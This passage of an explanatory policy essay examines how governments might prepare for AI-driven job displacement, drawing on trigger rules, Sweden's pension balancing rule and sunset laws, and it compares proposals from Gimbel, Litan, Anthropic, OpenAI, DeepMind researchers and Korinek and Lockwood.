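A rule designed to give fewer false alarms will usually give real ones later. Employ America, a research group, notes that an economy can already be in recession before a cautious rule is triggered. The right balance depends on how hard the resulting action is to reverse. A share purchase or a permanent benefit is harder to reverse than a one-time payment, so its trigger should have a higher threshold or a second condition.

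The Sahm rule would also miss slow displacement. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 points a year for a decade, it would climb 4 points without ever rising half a point within 12 months. The data can also be missing. Because of a government shutdown, the United States has no unemployment figure for October 2025, and FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* has a gap for that month. A law that depends on a monthly statistic should specify what happens when a month's figure is missing.

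### Does the cause matter?

A trigger based on unemployment doesn't require anyone to prove what caused a layoff, which was one of the main obstacles in the trade program. But an ordinary recession would also start programs designed for AI.

The capital share has the same problem. If Congress had decided to start buying stock when labor's share of business income fell below 53 percent, the purchases would have begun in 2026, although most of the long decline came before today's AI.

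Governments can deal with this by attaching triggers to policies that are useful whatever the cause. Dynan and colleagues think triggering help for displaced workers by mistake might do little harm, because trade and other technologies will keep displacing people. That argument is weaker for a basic income or a large tax on AI. A government could trigger those only after unemployment has stayed high for several years, since the unemployment caused by most recessions eventually fades.

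### Sweden's self-adjusting pensions

Sweden built an automatic balancing rule into a comprehensive reform of its public pension, whose costs would have risen steeply if the economy grew slowly. In 1991 the government appointed a working group with members from all seven parties in parliament to redesign the pension. Five of the parties, with nearly nine tenths of the seats, agreed on the principles in 1994. Parliament passed the main laws in 1998 and added the balancing rule in 2001.

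The reform was also phased in by year of birth, so no one close to retirement faced a sudden change. People born before 1938 stayed in the old system. Those born in 1938 received 20 percent of their pension under the new rules, and the share rose by 5 percentage points for each later year of birth, reaching 100 percent for people born in 1954.

Workers and employers now pay contributions worth 18.5 percent of pensionable income. Most of this money pays current pensions, but the state records it in a personal account, which normally grows in line with average incomes. The growth could become unaffordable if the number of workers fell, so each year officials calculate

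balance ratio = (contribution asset + reserve funds) / pension liability

The pension liability is everything the system owes to workers and pensioners. The contribution asset is one year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying money in and receiving it as a pension, about 32 years. If the ratio of assets to the liability falls below 1, the state multiplies the yearly growth factor for accounts and pensions by that ratio. With income growth of 4 percent and a ratio of 0.99, accounts grow by about 3 percent instead of 4, because 1.04 × 0.99 is about 1.03. After the ratio recovers, accounts grow faster than incomes until they have caught up.

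The financial crisis triggered the rule for the first time. At the end of 2008 the contribution asset was 6,477 billion kronor, the reserve funds had fallen to 707 billion and the liability was 7,428 billion, so the ratio of assets to liabilities was 0.967. Pensions would have fallen by about 4.5 percent in 2010, an election year.

Parliament softened the cut by changing the formula to average the value of the reserve funds over three years. This raised the ratio to 0.983, and pensions fell by 3.0 percent in 2010 and 4.3 percent in 2011. The government also lowered taxes on pensioners. Pensions had returned to their normal path by 2018. By then parliament had changed the rule again, so that a shortfall now reduces each year's increase by only a third as much.

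The parties behind the original agreement made these changes together, weakening the rule but keeping its purpose. The rule has kept the system solvent without emergency legislation, but it does not guarantee that pensions are enough to live on. If AI reduced the number of workers by 10 percent and average pay stayed the same, contributions would also fall by 10 percent. On the 2008 figures, that would lower the balance ratio by almost 9 points. The formula would then cut pensions year after year, even if the economy were richer than ever, because only parliament could bring in money from capital.

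### When legislatures override the rule

An American rule for doctors' pay fared much worse than the Swedish rule. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would cut payments to doctors from Medicare, the public health insurance for the elderly, if spending grew too fast. One cut of about 5 percent took effect in 2002, but Congress then blocked further cuts 17 times. The formula carried each blocked cut forward, so by 2015 doctors faced a 21 percent cut, and Congress repealed the formula.

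Sweden's rule probably survived because its cuts were smaller, pensioners could expect to regain what they lost, and most parties had committed themselves to it. Medicare's formula produced cuts too large for Congress to allow. A designer who expects resistance should therefore limit how much the rule can change payments in one year and keep postponed changes from accumulating.

Legislatures also override triggers that are too weak. Congress has passed temporary extensions of unemployment benefits in every recession since 1958, and after 1970 these came on top of Extended Benefits. They made benefits more generous but brought back the delays that the trigger was supposed to remove.

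Sharing control with the states can also weaken a trigger. States normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, and Acosta and colleagues found that 85 percent of the changes states made to their optional rules were responses to federal funding. Many states adopted the more generous trigger when the federal government paid the full cost, then dropped it when the money ended. Politics also played a part. Ten of the 12 states that still had not adopted that trigger in 2012 had given Barack Obama a below-median share of their votes in 2008. A single national rule with full federal funding would solve both problems, but states would lose the chance to experiment.

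### Laws that expire

A trigger can apply only the response its designers thought of, so someone still has to check whether that response works. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, is meant to force this check.

American states have tried this with sunset laws, which close agencies unless legislators renew them. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within five years 36 states had one. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent staff. The state has closed about 40 agencies since 1977, and legislators adopt most of the changes the staff recommend for the rest. An expiry date seems to lead to revision mainly when someone has the time and money to do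 the review.

Expiry dates with no required review often serve purposes other than evaluation. Congress set the 2001 tax cuts to expire after 2010 largely to satisfy its budget rules, then extended them and made most of them permanent in 2013. It did much the same with the 2017 individual tax cuts, making most of them permanent in 2025. Neither decision depended much on evidence about whether the cuts had worked.

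Expiry can also end a program that works, as it did with wage insurance for workers displaced by trade. Five times after the 2008 crisis, Congress let emergency unemployment benefits run out before renewing them. Even a short lapse does harm. When pandemic benefits lapsed in December 2020, Congress renewed the programs within days, but according to Bell and colleagues, about 185,000 Californians lost their payments and could not claim again until March.

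A scheduled review avoids sudden lapses but is easier to ignore. British law requires the government to review the state pension age regularly. The 2017 review led ministers to propose raising the age to 68 sooner than planned, but they didn't legislate. After the next review, in 2023, they postponed the decision until after the coming election.

Denmark combines a review with a formula. Under a 2006 agreement, the pension age follows life expectancy, and every five years parliament votes on the next increase, which takes effect 15 years later. In May 2025 it voted to raise the age to 70 in 2040. Politicians can still reject the formula's result, and the prime minister has said the increases can't continue indefinitely. But parliament has to vote on a specific age by a known date, which British ministers have been able to avoid.

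## How do current proposals for an AI economy handle the choice?

Dynan and colleagues describe three options for a government that doesn't yet know how AI will affect the economy. It could wait until the effects are clearer, start with modest policies and enlarge them later, or pass laws with automatic triggers. Waiting postpones the choice between incremental and comprehensive reform. Starting modestly is incremental reform, while triggers let a government agree on a large design in advance and use only the parts it needs. The government still has to decide what a law should do before it can add a trigger or a review.

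### Four scenarios for the next 30 years

Dynan and colleagues add four sets of AI effects to the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts to work out the conditions each option might face. The last two columns of the table show the differences from those forecasts.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
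|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared growth** | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 16 percent higher | Lower by 39 percent of GDP |
| **More inequality** | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 16 percent higher | Lower by 49 percent of GDP |
| **Job losses, with new jobs** | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth | 16 percent higher | Lower by 49 percent of GDP |
| **Lasting displacement** | 1 point | 6 percent | Capital owners in the top fifth | 35 percent higher | Lower by 49 percent of GDP |

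A 2 percent fall in the number of workers means about 3 million people would be out of work because of AI at any one time. Because different people would lose their jobs each year, many millions would be displaced over the three decades. A 6 percent fall would leave about 10 million people without work.

Faster growth alone would not pay for large new programs. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 30 years, and the ratio would still rise in all four scenarios. In the shared growth scenario, 30 of the 39 percentage points of improvement come from assuming that government spending will grow more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues suspect that part of this saving would not happen, because Congress has usually kept most kinds of spending roughly in line with GDP.

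The "lasting displacement" scenario has twice as much extra growth as the "more inequality" scenario, yet it reduces debt by the same amount because American law taxes capital lightly. Households in the top fifth pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax. For capital income from AI, Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of about 10 percent on ordinary returns from new investment and 28 percent on everything else. These average 19 percent, which they lower to 15 percent to allow for evasion. If the extra income went to both labor and capital in the top fifth and were taxed at the usual 25.9 percent, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP instead of 49. Existing taxes would therefore collect an unusually small share of the gains in the scenario where people would most need help.

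### Waiting for clearer evidence

A government that waits can aim its policies at problems that have already appeared. In The Argument, Gimbel uses radiology to show the risk of acting early. About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would soon do the work. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. If Congress had subsidized new careers for radiologists, it would have spent the money on people who didn't need it.

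Waiting is most valuable when different futures call for opposite policies. For decades, American governments have encouraged people to retire later because pensions for an aging population are expensive. In the lasting displacement scenario, Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress might instead lower the ages for full Social Security benefits and Medicare, so that older workers leave jobs for younger ones. Congress had a similar motive when it created Social Security in the 1930s. If it lowered the pension age now and AI's effects turned out to be small, pensions would cost more for no benefit, and people who had planned to retire early would fight any attempt to raise the age again.

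Policies that would help in most futures don't have to wait until AI's effects are clear. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* argues that uncertainty doesn't justify failing to pass measures that could help workers today. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts uneven effects across the labor market and favors targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping ones. Neither position depends on forecasting how many jobs AI will eliminate.

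### Starting small

Dynan and colleagues compare modest early policies to insurance. Their examples are a small, modernized version of Trade Adjustment Assistance and small public purchases of shares. Congress could expand either one more quickly than it could start a new program. They also think visible preparation might ease public anxiety about AI. They don't estimate what these policies would cost if the harsher scenarios never happened.

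For a rough version of such an estimate, suppose a small wage insurance program costs $500 million a year for ten years, and having it in place lets the government reach 3 million displaced workers two years sooner. If each year of waiting does $5,000 of harm to each worker, reaching them sooner prevents $30 billion of harm. The program's $5 billion cost is then worthwhile if the chance of displacement on that scale is more than one in six. This assumes that a small program can grow very quickly, which Trade Adjustment Assistance failed to do when Chinese imports surged.

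#### Repairing unemployment insurance

Gimbel would begin with unemployment insurance because it already exists in every state and covers job losses from any cause. She points out that industrial robots lowered American employment between 1990 and 2007, according to research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, but did not cause mass unemployment because most displaced workers eventually found other jobs. Unemployment insurance suits that kind of change because it supports people between jobs.

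Unemployment insurance works much less well for long absences from work than for short ones. A worker who earned $1,000 a week and receives half of that for 26 weeks gets $13,000. If she is out of work for two years, that replaces one eighth of her $104,000 in lost wages. Dynan and colleagues note that longer benefits would make finding a job less urgent, and cite evidence that people search harder when their benefits are about to end. But they also cite research showing that the best level of benefits is higher when jobs are scarce, because searching harder then achieves less.

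Unemployment insurance fails more fundamentally if jobs don't come back at all. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies. A reader's comment under Gimbel's article argues that even if Congress removed the time limit on benefits, and then the rule that recipients must keep applying for jobs, students who had never found a first job would still get nothing. The comment concludes that Congress would have to drop the work history requirement too, which would turn unemployment insurance into a basic income.

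Gimbel's proposal would take a lot of preparation, even though it sounds cautious. Unemployment insurance runs on 53 separate systems in the states and territories, and many of them need new computers, better defenses against fraud and a way to record the earnings of freelancers. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* goes further and recommends a national unemployment system, with a guaranteed minimum benefit, wider eligibility and triggers that expand support when layoffs rise. This would reform unemployment insurance comprehensively but leave the rest of the welfare system alone.

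#### Insuring people who change jobs

The economist Robert Litan would add a new program, insurance to protect workers from disruption caused by AI. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out its details and costs. Litan has supported this kind of policy since at least 2001, when he and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance that would pay displaced workers half of the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years after they lost their jobs.

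Insurance on those terms could be cheap. Suppose 1 million displaced workers a year take jobs that pay $10,000 less than their old ones, and each receives $5,000 a year for two years. About 2 million people would receive payments at any time, and the program would cost $10 billion a year, or roughly $60 per American worker.

The main benefit of wage insurance is that it rewards people for going back to work, since they receive nothing until they have a job. The American evaluation by Hyman, Kovak and Leive was encouraging, but Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany found weaker results. Wage insurance may also discourage people from looking for a better job or learning new skills. Dynan and colleagues point out that some people find it unfair, because two workers in the same job on the same pay receive different amounts if one used to earn more. Wage insurance also helps very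 few people if there are few jobs to move into.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, is designing a version called "livelihood insurance" that would not require proof of why each person lost a job. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which announced funding for the project, the insurance would start when conditions changed broadly across an occupation. A translator could qualify because demand for translators had collapsed, without showing that her own clients had switched to AI.

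### Deciding in advance what will happen later

Several proposals try to prepare for both temporary and lasting displacement. In *Resilient by Design* (2025), the economist Ioana Marinescu recommends two safety nets. One, suited to a short rise in unemployment, would extend unemployment benefits and provide retraining and wage insurance to people displaced by AI. The other would guarantee an income if joblessness became widespread and lasting. Separating them is useful because otherwise a program designed to move people into jobs would have to support people for whom there are no jobs. But a government would still have to judge which situation it was in, and a long slump looks much like lasting displacement for the first year or two.

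#### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 groups policies into three tiers by the level of unemployment. Each tier is meant to give the economy time to adapt and governments time to judge whether they need the next tier. The company says its recommendations fit the AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year.

With unemployment at about 5 percent, the government would extend the new children's capital accounts to adults and fund wage insurance. It would pay for short training courses linked to employers, and give tax credits to firms that move staff into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. It would also pay states to make licensed occupations easier to enter.

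At about 10 percent, longer unemployment benefits would start automatically in every state. People whose benefits had run out would receive monthly payments for basic needs, as would people who had searched for a first job without success, including young workers whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover. Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement, provided they applied to every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to rivals.

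Under Anthropic's proposal, if unemployment rose above historical peaks, benefits would gradually move from a share of past pay toward the same amount for everyone. Anthropic argues that tying benefits to past pay becomes harder to justify as the years pass. Germany made a similar change with Hartz IV, and experienced workers who lost their higher benefits stayed angry for years. Beyond this, the company lists possible taxes and ways to share income, but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

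Anthropic also warns that some policies for a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by "entrenching the link between income and employment". It expects to phase out some of its early policies if displacement becomes permanent. These probably include tax credits for keeping staff, because they provide public money through jobs. Wage insurance does so too, but Anthropic would make it larger and longer-lasting in the highest tier. Ending the tax credits could be difficult, since employers and workers would by then rely on the money. A law creating such programs could set conditions for ending them as well as for starting them.

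The thresholds are a weak point in the framework. In Dynan and colleagues' lasting displacement scenario, 6 percent fewer people have jobs, but two thirds of the fall comes from people leaving the labor force. Unemployment that began at 5 percent would rise only to 7, so it would never reach the 10 percent tier, even though capital owners would receive all the gains from AI. Anthropic doesn't say what levels of its other indicators, such as participation, should lead to action. "Historical peaks" is also ambiguous, because American unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020 but about 25 percent in 1933.

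#### OpenAI's twenty ideas

OpenAI said in August that it wants "new approaches rather than adjustments to existing policy". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* called the company's April paper more "visionary and comprehensive" than anything governments had produced. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists 11 ideas for the economy and 9 for managing the risks of AI. The economic ideas include a public wealth fund, taxes that rely more on capital, benefits that follow workers between jobs, more jobs in care and education, and a formal say for employees in how their employers use AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that the paper also proposes trials of a 32-hour working week.

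But this is a list of separate steps rather than a comprehensive design. It has no order or timetable, and OpenAI invites readers to choose among the ideas. Some of them may be complementary, which would make choosing among them risky. Two of them, moving taxes from wages to capital and detaching benefits from jobs, appeared in the earlier invented example, where a government that adopted only one did worse than if it had adopted neither.

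OpenAI's plan for safety nets is also less radical than its language suggests. Governments would first make existing programs such as unemployment insurance, food assistance and Social Security work properly at a large scale. They would then define extra cash, training and wage insurance to start when disruption from AI passed set thresholds. OpenAI rejects incremental updates and the economist Gimbel rejects new programs, but Gimbel could support the first step, so both would begin with much the same work.

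#### A policy for every scenario

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, evaluates 11 policies for an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It compares the policies by their effect on people's welfare, how much agency and democratic power they give people, how well they hold up in different futures, and how feasible they are. By including agency, the paper distinguishes a policy that leaves citizens dependent on a monthly payment from one that provides the same income but gives them some control.

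A separate DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses multiple automated agents to evaluate 24 policies under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labor. It recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax.

In decision theory, the regret of a policy is how much worse it turns out than the best policy would have been. Suppose a repaired unemployment system scores 10 if AI's effects are small and 2 if they are lasting, a basic income scores 3 and 10 in the same two cases, and a negative income tax scores 8 in both. The largest regret is 8 for unemployment insurance, 7 for the basic income and only 2 for the negative income tax, even though the negative income tax is not the best policy in either case. Comparing policies by their largest regret has the advantage of not requiring probabilities, which Dynan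 and colleagues find too hard to assign. It still requires scores, and an automated evaluation can't supply experience of economies that have never existed.

A negative income tax also adjusts without a trigger. If it guarantees $15,000 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of other income, someone who earns $40,000 gets nothing. If her earnings fall to $10,000, she gets a payment of $10,000, whether or not AI caused the fall and whatever the unemployment rate is. Officials would need up-to-date records of her income, as they did for Universal Credit. The main difficulty is that the total cost would rise as wages fell. If nobody had any other income, it would cost as much as paying everyone $15,000. The policy can therefore last only if the government can raise money from something other than wages.

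#### Changing taxes in two stages

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood address that difficulty in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). They expect AI to weaken taxes on labor first and taxes on human consumption later, and propose a different tax base for each stage.

As wages shrink, governments would rely more on taxing what people spend. Suppose an owner of AI shares gains $10 million and spends $1 million of it. A 20 percent consumption tax would collect $200,000 now and more as she spent the rest. The tax doesn't discourage her from investing. Dynan and colleagues note that it could also reach large gains made before Congress introduced it, as long as investors had not yet spent them, so the government would lose less revenue by waiting than it would with many other taxes. But she could use her unspent wealth to influence politics in the meantime. Poor families also spend a larger share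 of their income than rich ones, so the tax would need an exemption for ordinary spending or a payment to everyone. Dynan and colleagues report that Korinek and Lockwood would use the revenue for a basic income.

In the later stage, AI systems would produce most output and use much of it to build more machines. Human spending would be a small part of the economy, so governments would have to tax the AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to deciding how much to harvest from a growing stock, such as a forest. Suppose the machines grow in value by 20 percent a year before tax, and the government takes a share at the end of each year. Taking 10 percent raises five times as much as taking 2 percent in the first year, but it leaves less to grow, so after about 19 years the lower rate raises more each year. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value income now compared with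 income for later generations.

The plan's two stages can come decades apart, or one may never come, depending on events. The plan still requires early preparation, because the United States would have to build a system for collecting a value-added tax, the usual way to tax consumption. The United States is the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without a national one.

### How the proposals compare

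| Proposal | Scope | Speed | Ease of revision | If effects are small | If effects are temporary | If effects are lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gimbel** | One existing program | Pays now, but repairs take years | Easy to change benefit levels | Helps in ordinary recessions | Good fit | Benefits run out |
| **Litan** | One new insurance program | Needs a new payment system | Fairly easy, since payments are temporary | Costs little | Good fit | Support ends too soon |
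| **Anthropic** | Welfare, labor, ownership and perhaps taxes | Expands as unemployment rises | Plans to end some early policies | Accounts, training and wage insurance | Longer benefits | Equal payments, with taxes undecided |
| **OpenAI** | Twenty separate ideas | No timetable | Varies widely | Repairs are still useful | Extra support while disruption is high | Wealth fund and taxes on capital |
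| **DeepMind research paper** | Negative income tax and industrial policy | Quick once income records exist | Rates are easy to change, but ending it is hard | Helps people who are already poor | Payments rise, then fall | Continues if revenue holds up |
| **Korinek and Lockwood** | Taxes and basic income | Two stages, with no fixed dates | Tax rates are easy to change | Little need for change | Little need for change | Replaces lost taxes on wages |

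Gimbel's proposal to repair unemployment insurance and Korinek and Lockwood's proposal for a consumption tax could work better together than either would alone. Unemployment insurance can pay people now but does not address lasting joblessness, so a consumption tax could fund longer support once it is set up, which would take years. Pursuing both would commit the government to very little, because it could keep the new tax low until it needed the money.

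### Who writes the plan?

AI companies wrote several of the most detailed plans and are paying for much of the research into alternatives. OpenAI will give 14 projects $1 million in grants, plus up to $1 million in credit for using its models. Recipients include the Tax Foundation, which will study how to tax an AI economy, and a joint commission of AEI and the Urban Institute, which will link signs of disruption to policies prepared in advance. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, a founder of Raise Us describes a set of pilot programs for workers that starts with $500 million, much of it from companies including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

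These companies know useful things about what AI will soon be able to do, and governments have few plans of their own. But the companies also have a large stake in the result. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* praises OpenAI's redistribution ideas but notes that the company, then worth $852 billion, depends financially on the wide adoption of AI. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism", meaning that generous welfare ideas could distract from regulation of the companies.

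Some of the proposals would directly benefit the companies that made them. OpenAI's list includes a "right to AI", which could lead governments to buy its products for the public. The list also includes a faster expansion of the electricity grid, which its data centers need. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share, but its framework is far more specific about programs for workers than about taxes on AI companies. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, since a wage insurance program works equally well whoever suggested it. The larger risk is that a legislature that takes its list of options from these companies may never consider the policies they would most dislike.

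OpenAI says that technology companies shouldn't make these choices alone. One alternative is a working group from all political parties, like the one that redesigned Sweden's pensions. Anthropic suggests a small government unit to track AI's effects and test institutions against possible shocks. Such a unit could also check the companies' forecasts and estimate the cost of proposals that no company had reason to fund.

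Large reform plans need public consent as well as expert review, and the public may want something different from what the plans emphasize. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots doing almost any job better and more cheaply than people. Two thirds thought this would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should get an income in such a world, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job, 31 percent chose a basic income, and 24 percent were unsure.

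Public jobs on that scale would need their own design. In the 1930s, two federal programs each employed about 3 million people out of a labor force of 50 million, many of them in construction. Construction now requires more skill and equipment, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and the elderly, which require less of both and provide care many families can't afford. Anthropic and OpenAI both favor more work of this kind, but neither centers its plan on a job guarantee. No option has close to majority support, so a government that committed to a basic income today would be doing so before the public had decided what it wants.

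### What has become law?

Congress has enacted little of this apart from the Trump accounts. Trade Adjustment Assistance was still closed to newly displaced workers in July 2026. Sanders introduced his bill for a public stake in AI companies in June. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI, which would reveal problems sooner.

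Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, according to AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), which opposes a basic income. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a large plan would need support from both parties or from him.

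States are acting separately, and Brookings describes early policies that include limits on automation without human oversight and a "right to retraining" for workers. These policies could give Congress results to compare, as Wisconsin's unemployment law might have done in the 1930s if Congress had waited. OpenAI's grant recipients are also due to report in 2027, possibly after the new Congress has started writing its bills.
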